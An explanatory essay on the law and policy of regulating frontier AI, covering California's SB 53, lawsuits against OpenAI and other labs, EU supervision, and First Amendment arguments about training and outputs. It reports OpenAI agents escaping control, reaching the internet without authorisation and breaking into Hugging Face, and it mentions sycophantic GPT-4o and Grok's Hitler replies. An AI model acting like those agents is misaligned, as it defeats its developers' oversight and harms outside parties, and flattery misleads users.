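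An agreement among competitors is also legally risky. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit may well fail, because public statements of support are not a binding deal and a court would have to decide whether there was an agreement at all. But a company's lawyers will now be more cautious about any joint plan. A statute that imposed the same precautions on every company would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

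The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most formal voluntary arrangement so far. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). California does not require an outside audit, so the accord could improve on the state's law if the companies carry it out.

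Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. A signatory under pressure from a rival can cut the auditor's access or leave, risking only embarrassment. The accord therefore does little about the racing problem. It also does not bind developers that never signed.

Consumer protection law can also give public promises some legal force, because it forbids companies to deceive people. California uses this theory in its suit, claiming that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it failed to follow its own policies. If the claim succeeds, companies will have to take their safety promises more seriously. They will also have a reason to promise less or use vaguer language, unless a law sets a minimum that they cannot negotiate away.

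Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have suggested a broader alternative, in which society adapts to powerful AI and learns to withstand its failures. They compare this to how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer without stopping people from driving (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The comparison supports regulating developers more than leaving them alone, because American law has required carmakers to fit seat belts since 1968, in addition to regulating drivers.

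### Insurance

Insurance could in theory correct the externality without a detailed rulebook, because an insurer has its own money at risk and so has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Suppose the company in the first example had to insure the full $100 billion. If the 1% and 0.5% are yearly chances, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The company would then spend the $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums.

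Insurance against an AI catastrophe would be hard to find. In an amended filing for its share offering on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a case against five developers, quotes this passage as evidence. Companies write such filings partly to protect themselves from investors who might later sue, so they tend to list every danger they can think of. The statement is still a problem for proposals to replace regulation entirely with private insurance.

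Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and AI has caused no disaster on this scale. They may find it easier to price smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the damage is limited and victims can estimate it. For the largest harms, the more useful precedent is nuclear power, where the insurance arrangement depends on a statute. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, and it limits what they owe beyond that.

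### Liability and California's suit

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Its main advantage over detailed rules is that legislators do not have to guess in advance which precautions will matter. A company that knows its own systems can choose the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit. As described earlier, liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it has, and because victims must learn what happened and be willing to sue.

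California dropped liability provisions from SB 53 and weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The enacted law also gives private parties no right to sue a developer that violates the law's main duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

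The state is now trying to use older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

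The penalties alone could be tiny. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could reach a much larger figure by counting the people OpenAI misled. Losing profits would hurt more, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

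OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It cites its published technical reports and the safeguards it has added since July, and says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims. The reply has some merit as a policy argument, because a judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors, while a statute would apply to all of them.

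### The suit to halt advanced AI development

On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They ask for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model (Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). If granted, the order would restrict training far more than any American statute does.

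The suit relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta's. The nonprofits argue that the companies violate California's public policy in favour of safe AI development, create a public nuisance and interfere with other people's computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself;
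- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Much of their evidence comes from statements by the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and warnings from Altman and Elon Musk. These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. They are weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is, because an executive's estimate is still a guess, and they do not show that any particular training run is unlawful.

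The plaintiffs must first show that they may sue. They say the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, as long as the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. That ruling helps the plaintiffs, but they still have to prove the diversion.

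The order they want would also require a judge to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, when a new version may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. It would leave other American developers and all Chinese ones free to continue, so the strongest form of the China argument would apply to it. The companies could also argue that California's legislature considered these risks when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. That argument isn't decisive, because a law that doesn't forbid something doesn't necessarily permit it, but a judge may hesitate to impose a freeze that legislators never voted for.

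Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no defence filing or ruling by 13 November. Eight other states that sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, have asked for a narrower limit on development. They want the court to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge may find that condition no easier to apply.

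### What SB 53 did and did not do in July

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the break-in. Opponents of regulation can cite this, but there is much less evidence for the separate claim that rules on training cannot work.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to take the precautions that would have mattered most. Companies write their own safety frameworks, and the law sets no specific standard for isolating or monitoring a model under test. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to fill this gap. OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It had previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks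 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request suggests that OpenAI considers such a duty practical, although a company in the middle of a scandal also has reasons to sound cooperative.

The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident either, since nobody was hurt. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But LawAI says it is "far from clear" whether the California, New York and Illinois laws required a report. At the least, a company that wanted to stay silent would have had a plausible legal argument. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow enough that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, according to DWT (2025), a law firm's summary.

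A broader rule might have led to an earlier warning. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had covered escapes that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of late May by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Its managers would have had to describe the problem to an outsider while there was still time to fix it, although a report alone would not have stopped the agents, and the state office that receives reports cannot halt a training run.

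The public can't easily tell what companies have reported under SB 53, because they file incident reports confidentially with California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). On that schedule, the office could have received two of these risk summaries from OpenAI by July, but the public does not know whether OpenAI mentioned escaping agents in either.

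Enforcement has been just as hard to see. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". California does not appear to have penalised anyone under the Act since then, and Bonta's suit in November relied on other laws. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had predicted this weakness. The law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their own commitments, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

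Supporters of SB 53 never claimed that it would prevent every accident. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later, and to let the government verify companies' claims. Ziosi calls it a critical first step and wants California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Wiener, the law's author, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but does not consider the work finished.

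Even by this more modest standard, SB 53 did poorly in July. The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. harmoniousdiscourse points out in *The Courtesy Regime* that two other companies could have kept quiet. Bonta's investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. He complains that OpenAI has otherwise answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and heavily redacted messages. OpenAI implicitly disputes this by describing the relationship as constructive. The investigation is modest evidence that legal powers can bring out facts that companies have not volunteered, though slowly and after the harm.

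### What supervision in Europe has produced

The European Union has stronger powers than California. It can demand information from the developers of the most capable models, order them to reduce risks, and fine them. After the summer's incidents, its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, partly because its main duties apply to models that a company offers in the EU, and some of the models involved were never released.

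The European rules did not prevent the incidents either, although they already required developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. This is somewhat better evidence against regulation than SB 53's record, because the European rules require more. But the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, after the break-in, so in July a company that neglected its duties had little to fear. No fine has become public since then, but four months is a short time for such an investigation. The first real test will be whether the AI Office can get full answers about models that companies trained but never sold.

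## Whether training a model is protected speech

An American legislature that imposes duties on AI training may have to defend them under the First Amendment. The first question would be whether the amendment covers training at all, which no American court appears to have decided yet.

The argument that the First Amendment covers training runs as follows:

1. Computer code is speech, and a model is a kind of code.
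2. The First Amendment protects making speech as well as publishing it.
3. Developers make editorial choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when they select training data and tune a model.
4. A law that limits training therefore limits speech.

Premises 1 and 3 are separate reasons to treat a model as speech, so the argument needs only one of them. It also needs premise 2, because training happens before anyone publishes the model.

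### Code as speech

The slogan "code is speech" comes from three federal appeals court decisions issued about 25 years ago. Judge Krause reviewed them in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for printing guns. All three earlier cases involved people who wanted to publish a program. The decisions depended partly on the difference between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, the translation that a computer runs.

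In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program, and federal export rules required him to get a licence first. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work, so source code in that field was expression. It took no position on object code. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was a tool for building a machine. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding precedent, even in California, where several leading AI developers are based.

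The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor's challenge to the same export rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers exchange ideas in it. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They considered what a program does only when choosing the level of review, which was intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

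*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asked whom a programmer addresses through code:

- Instructions to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense.
- Communication with a person who uses the program is sometimes speech.
- Communication with another programmer is presumably speech, even in object code.

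The defendant had posted the code online where programmers could read it, so the First Amendment applied. The court still ruled against him, upholding the federal ban on distributing such programs under intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than anything it expressed.

These decisions help a developer who wants to publish its training code, the readable program that engineers write to control a training run, but they help much less if the developer wants to run that code. A training run consists of instructions to thousands of chips, the kind of communication that *Corley* treats as never protected. A federal challenge to a limit on training in New York would have to overcome that part of the decision.

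### The gun-printing case

Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The company and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, whose territory includes New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument. It agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts cannot assume it does. Whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. A court should look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

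Krause explained that the musical score was a poor comparison because playing music is always expressive, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, though nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. In her view, laws against distributing ransomware do not violate free speech merely because somebody wrote the ransomware.

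The court dismissed the case over gun-printing files because the complaint listed types of file without explaining what they contained or how people used them. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add those facts, and they declined. The court did not hold that gun-printing files fall outside the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can persuade a judge that the code is expressive.

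A company seeking protection for a training run would struggle with most of the court's factors. The instructions go to chips, the purpose is to produce a working model, and the result is a file of numbers that nobody reads for its message. The company would have a better case if it could point to choices about ideas within the run, and premise 3 is an attempt to identify such choices.

The law could still change, because the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. In their petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) claim that the appeals courts now disagree, and ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed a reply on 25 November after the justices requested one, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). A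 win for the plaintiffs would only partly help AI developers, who would still have to show that a training run, or the weights it produces, is communicative.

### Making speech and publishing it

Premise 2 has strong support. If a state could ban writing novels, it would not need to ban selling them. The Supreme Court noted in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. A year later the Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to an Illinois law against recording conversations. It held that the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid making one.

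Supporters of the premise also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies' sales staff used the records to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Supreme Court struck the law down, writing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Training uses information to create a model that produces more information, so on a broad reading the case would cover the whole process.

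Krause read *Sorrell* more narrowly. The justices had assumed for the sake of argument that the prescription records were a mere commodity, and they ruled against Vermont because it wanted to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The sentence about creating information was not needed for the result, so it does not bind lower courts. On this reading, *Sorrell* would help a developer if a state let companies train on medical records for every purpose except advertising drugs. It would not help much against a limit on the size of training runs, which applies whatever the data contain.

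*Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) comes closer to a limit on size, because it concerned the materials for making speech. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publishers used and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Star Tribune paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, even though ink expresses nothing and Minnesota had shown no wish to punish the newspaper. A government that can single out the press for a special tax can threaten to raise it whenever it dislikes the coverage. Supporters of the free-speech argument see computation as the modern equivalent of ink.

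Those who argue that training a model is protected speech could cite *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending. The Court reasoned that nearly every way of reaching the public costs money, so a limit on spending reduces the amount of political speech. If chips are as necessary to AI as money is to a campaign, a compute cap might reduce speech in the same way.

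Both cases, though, involved laws aimed at speakers. Minnesota's ink tax fell only on publications, and the limits in *Buckley* applied to political spending. Newspapers pay the same income tax and obey the same labour laws as other businesses. A film studio that blows up a car for a scene has to follow fire regulations, and applying those regulations during filming does not make them a constitutional restriction on film-making. A duty to keep an agent inside a secure test environment looks much more like the fire regulations than the ink tax.

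Premise 2 also depends on whether the product is speech. Courts protect writing and recording because the finished book or recording is speech. If a model's outputs are not the developer's speech, the right to create speech does not cover creating the model.

### Unreadable weights and editorial choices

The best-known reply to the free-speech argument is *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024). They wrote it while California was considering SB 1047, and disagreed among themselves about the bill's merits. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as communication when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The professors argue that a model's weights meet neither condition. An algorithm sets the weights, not a human, and no one can read them, since it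 took leading experts months even to begin to interpret a medium-sized model.

They also argue that the models are designed to produce text on nearly any subject, including facts the developer's engineers do not know and opinions they reject. A law that restricts weights because of what a model can do therefore differs from a law that restricts a message.

The fact that nobody can read a file of model weights does not alone settle whether training a model is protected speech. Nobody reads the raw numbers in a music file or a digital photograph either. A listener needs software to turn the music file into sound, yet the First Amendment plainly protects the song. The comparison is imperfect because the musician has heard the song and chosen to release it, while a developer has seen almost none of what its model will produce.

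The Supreme Court has also been more flexible about messages than the professors' test suggests. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), it held that a parade's organisers did not need a narrow, clearly stated message to claim protection. The Court observed that such a requirement would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. But paintings and parades are familiar forms of expression, and a court might require more evidence that a general-purpose tool conveys a message.

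The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager, that developers express themselves when they select training data, fine-tune a model, write its standing instructions and filter its answers. This argument locates the expression in the developers' choices rather than in the numbers that make up the model. For comparison, a law that told an anthology's editor which poems to include would clearly restrict her speech, even though she wrote none of them.

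The argument is stronger for post-training than for pre-training. In pre-training, software filters trillions of tokens that no employee will read, largely to remove duplicates and junk. Companies make some judgments about content at this stage, such as whether to exclude pornography, but they make many more in post-training, when staff write example answers, rate outputs and set down principles for how the model should behave. Anthropic publishes its principles in a "constitution" and OpenAI in a "Model Spec", and both documents address how to discuss contested political questions. It is hard to argue that a company expresses nothing when it decides how its model should talk about abortion and trains the model accordingly.

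Salib and colleagues accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They describe general AI systems as tools that people use, among other things, to compose or refine their own expression, and say that the First Amendment protects such tools, though less than it protects speech itself.

The editorial argument is therefore a good objection to a law that tells developers which ideas to train into a model. It is a much weaker objection to duties to report the size of a training run, secure the weights or keep test agents off the internet, since a developer can comply without changing any editorial choice. A duty to train a model to refuse questions about making a virus falls in between. It changes how the model answers, but the reason for the duty is what someone could do with the answer.

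### Four hard cases

Suppose an environmental group's staff write 5,000 sample conversations and fine-tune an open-weight model on them so that it argues for closing coal plants. Everyone would agree that the conversations are speech, and the tuned model is close to an interactive pamphlet. If a state banned models trained to oppose coal, the First Amendment would apply and the ban would almost certainly fail, because it would target one side of a political debate. But the group would have no more right than anyone else to ignore a rule about securing dangerous weights.

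Commercial models can lean the same way, though less completely. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Elon Musk has repeatedly had xAI's Grok adjusted to suit users who want more right-wing content. In July 2025, shortly after xAI publicised an update that instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in replies to users, and it soon went offline for a time. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because it suggests that an owner can deliberately give a model a political slant, which looks editorial, and that the model may then produce statements the owner will not stand behind.

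A protein-design model is the easiest case for regulators. It learns from the amino acid sequences of known proteins and generates sequences for new proteins that a laboratory can make. Salib and colleagues list protein design among AI's "entirely non-expressive purposes". A scientist who publishes one of the sequences in a journal is speaking, but that does not make the model's training speech. Courts have similarly treated aeronautical charts as technical products that people rely on, even though the charts contain information. The lower compute threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order was probably the least vulnerable to a free-speech challenge of any that American governments have adopted.

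A law could bar everyone from running any computation above 10^27 operations, whether to train a chatbot or to forecast the weather. Salib and colleagues compare safety rules of this sort to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) supports their argument. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookstore where prostitution took place, because the closure law had nothing to do with books. The Court added that it would scrutinise more closely a law that penalised conduct with a significant expressive element or singled out people engaged in expression.

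A developer could reply that such a cap would, in practice, apply almost only to AI companies. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10^27, so hardly anyone else would ever approach the limit. Minnesota's tax on ink and paper also looked broader than it was, because an exemption left only 11 publishers paying it. The comparison has some force, but Minnesota taxed a group defined by its role as the press, while a compute cap would select companies by the size of a computation that legislators consider dangerous. Unless there was evidence that legislators wanted to weaken AI companies as speakers, a limit on a powerful resource like compute would not become a speech law just because some of its users speak.

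The analysis would be different if a state limited only newspaper companies to training runs of 10^24 operations and let every other business exceed that limit. *Minneapolis Star* would apply directly, and the newspapers would not have to prove that weights or computation express anything, just as the Star Tribune did not have to prove that ink does. The state would need a compelling reason to treat the press differently. It would struggle to find one, because a training run is no more dangerous when a newspaper company conducts it.

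### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The free-speech argument about training reached a court in April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI Act, SB 24-205. The act, due to take effect on 30 June, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age and other protected characteristics. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000.

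xAI called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). It argued that the law would force it to change Grok's training, fine-tuning, standing instructions and outputs to fit the state's views on contested subjects (racial justice in particular). Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, notes that the company relied partly on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. xAI also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on social media platforms' choices about which posts to show.

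The company made three other kinds of claim:

- The law reached conduct outside Colorado. xAI has no offices there, and it said it might have to retrain a model that people use across the whole country.
- Key terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague to follow.
- The law violated equal protection, because its definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

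xAI's free-speech claim was narrower than the argument that all training is speech. It objected to a state deciding which views a model should reflect, so a victory would not have shown that a compute cap or a security rule restricts expression. The claim also had weaknesses. Colorado could have answered that refusing someone a job because of race is conduct, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Nor was retraining clearly necessary. xAI itself said that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), and the last of those might leave the weights alone.

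The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, with legal claims based only on equal protection. The Justice Department argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate in order to remove statistical disparities, and that its diversity exemption authorised discrimination. The department's announcement also accused Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into AI products (Justice Department, 2026), which sounds like a free-speech complaint, but the department did not ask the court to rule that training is speech. The federal government may want to restrict dangerous models itself, which gives it some reason to avoid that position.

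No judge has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. The order also covered any replacement that the legislature passed that session. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care over algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift towards telling consumers when automated tools are in use, explaining unfavourable decisions, correcting errors and providing human review. Little of this would require a developer to retrain a model. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

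The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). xAI can request its injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November. If xAI goes ahead, it will probably have to focus on the disclosure duties, so the case may never produce a decision about training.

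### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of AI regulation have tried to protect computation by statute, which avoids having to prove that it is speech. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, is the leading example. Under the act, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

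That test closely resembles strict scrutiny, and it applies to a weather simulation or a protein-design model as well as to a chatbot. A developer in Montana would not have to show that its weights convey a message. The Act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a risk management policy.

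The Act would probably give a developer a good case against a Montana agency or county that capped training runs on its own initiative. It would be less useful against a duty to publish a safety plan, which does not obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer. The meaning of "lawful" is also somewhat uncertain. If the state made a type of training run illegal, officials could argue that the run no longer had a lawful purpose. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the Act with very little effect.

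An ordinary statute also does not bind the legislature that passed it. Montana could adopt a licensing law for AI training next year and exempt it from the Act. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution, which would be much harder to undo. Neither a state statute nor a state constitution could block a federal rule, because federal law overrides both. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its emergency powers, a company training a model in Montana would have to obey an order to stop, and its only free-speech defence would be the First Amendment.

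## Whether a model's output is protected speech

A law that restricts what a model may say often also restricts how developers can train it. Suppose a legislature bans chatbots from flattering their users. A filter that scans finished answers for banned words would catch little flattery, because flattery is mostly a matter of tone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that agreed with users too readily, and traced the fault partly to training that had rewarded answers users liked. To comply with the ban, a developer would probably have to change that kind of training.

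A company can meet some output rules without retraining its model. After Minnesota banned tools that make fake nude pictures of real people, xAI kept its image generator, Grok Imagine, and added restrictions for users in that state. It could do this because it runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters, so the developer has to rely mainly on training, which users can sometimes undo as well.

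Whether outputs are speech also matters because the right to create speech covers training a model only if the model produces speech.

### Developers, users and listeners

Both sides of the scholarly debate accept that an AI system has no constitutional rights today, so any protection for its outputs must belong to a person or a company.

The developer could claim the model's outputs as its own expression. That theory would protect the developer's choices about what the model produces from government restriction, even if no customer objected to the restriction. It could also cover a model still in training, just as the First Amendment covers a novelist's unpublished drafts.

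A user could claim that the model is a tool for speaking. Someone who has a model draw a political cartoon would then have much the same right as someone who draws it by hand. This argument is weaker for a student who asks a chatbot how vaccines work, because she is trying to learn something rather than express it.

She could instead claim a listener's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee requested it in writing. Although the foreign governments that sent the mail had no First Amendment rights, the Americans who might read it did. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini considers whether this right could protect AI output that has no human speaker.

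The listener theory gives much less protection to an unreleased model, because the public is not yet receiving anything from it. Free-speech arguments against rules on training and internal use therefore depend mainly on the developer theory.

### Salib against Volokh, Lemley and Henderson

Peter Salib, one of the three law professors who argued that model weights are not speech, makes a broader case in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib (2024) reasons roughly as follows:

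1. An output is protected speech only if someone with First Amendment rights communicates through it.
2. The AI system has no such rights.
3. The developer does not communicate through the outputs, because it builds a system that can say almost anything and has no particular message in mind.
4. The user does not communicate through them either, because the model decides what to say in reply to a prompt.
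5. Laws on outputs can still burden people who listen or who use the model to help them speak, but the First Amendment protects those activities less strongly than speech itself.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, an article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*:

1. The First Amendment protects speech and not only speakers, so people may have a right to read what a program writes even though the program has no rights.
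2. Users also have a right to speak with the program's help. The authors compare AI to cameras and voice recorders, as quoted in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*
3. A company may be speaking through a program that it designs and trains, although people are less directly involved than when they write the words themselves.

Both articles recognise that listeners and users have First Amendment interests, but they disagree about how strong those interests are and whether the developer is speaking.

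Precedent on listeners favours Volokh and his co-authors where a law targets ideas. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Lamont* even though the senders had no rights, and a state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would probably lose too. But the Court has sometimes protected listeners only weakly. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it accepted that American professors had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but let the government refuse him a visa because officials had given a legitimate reason. Both cases also involved a human author. People learn from thermometers, which have no author, but nobody thinks that a law on their accuracy restricts speech. A chatbot's essay on abortion is much more like a pamphlet than a temperature reading, but a protein model's output may not be.

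An article in Lawfare compares AI companies to newspaper publishers, who set an editorial direction without writing every story. It also reports a reply from Dan Burk, a law professor, who compares AI output to patterns in clouds, where people find meaning that nobody put there. Burk's comparison goes too far, because companies shape a model's output by paying people to rate its answers and adjusting its weights accordingly. Still, a newspaper's reporter knows what her story says, whereas when a model answers a question about plumbing, often nobody at the company has an opinion on the matter or will ever see the answer.

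Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy turn this into a general test, "speech certainty", under which speech counts only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* notes that the test would exclude a range of machine-learning products, from spam filters to chatbots. The test seems too strict. A radio station that broadcasts live calls doesn't know what its callers will say, yet a law against broadcasting calls that criticise the governor would plainly violate the station's rights.

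In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that judges decide case by case how closely a model's output is connected to a human. They would ask whether prompts meaningfully shape the results, whether the system operates independently of instructions, and how much of the training data people wrote. He thinks today's chatbots still have enough of a human connection. The questions about prompts and independence are sensible, but the share of human-written data shows little about who is speaking now, because its writers are not speaking through the model.

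### Editorial choice in *Moody v. NetChoice*

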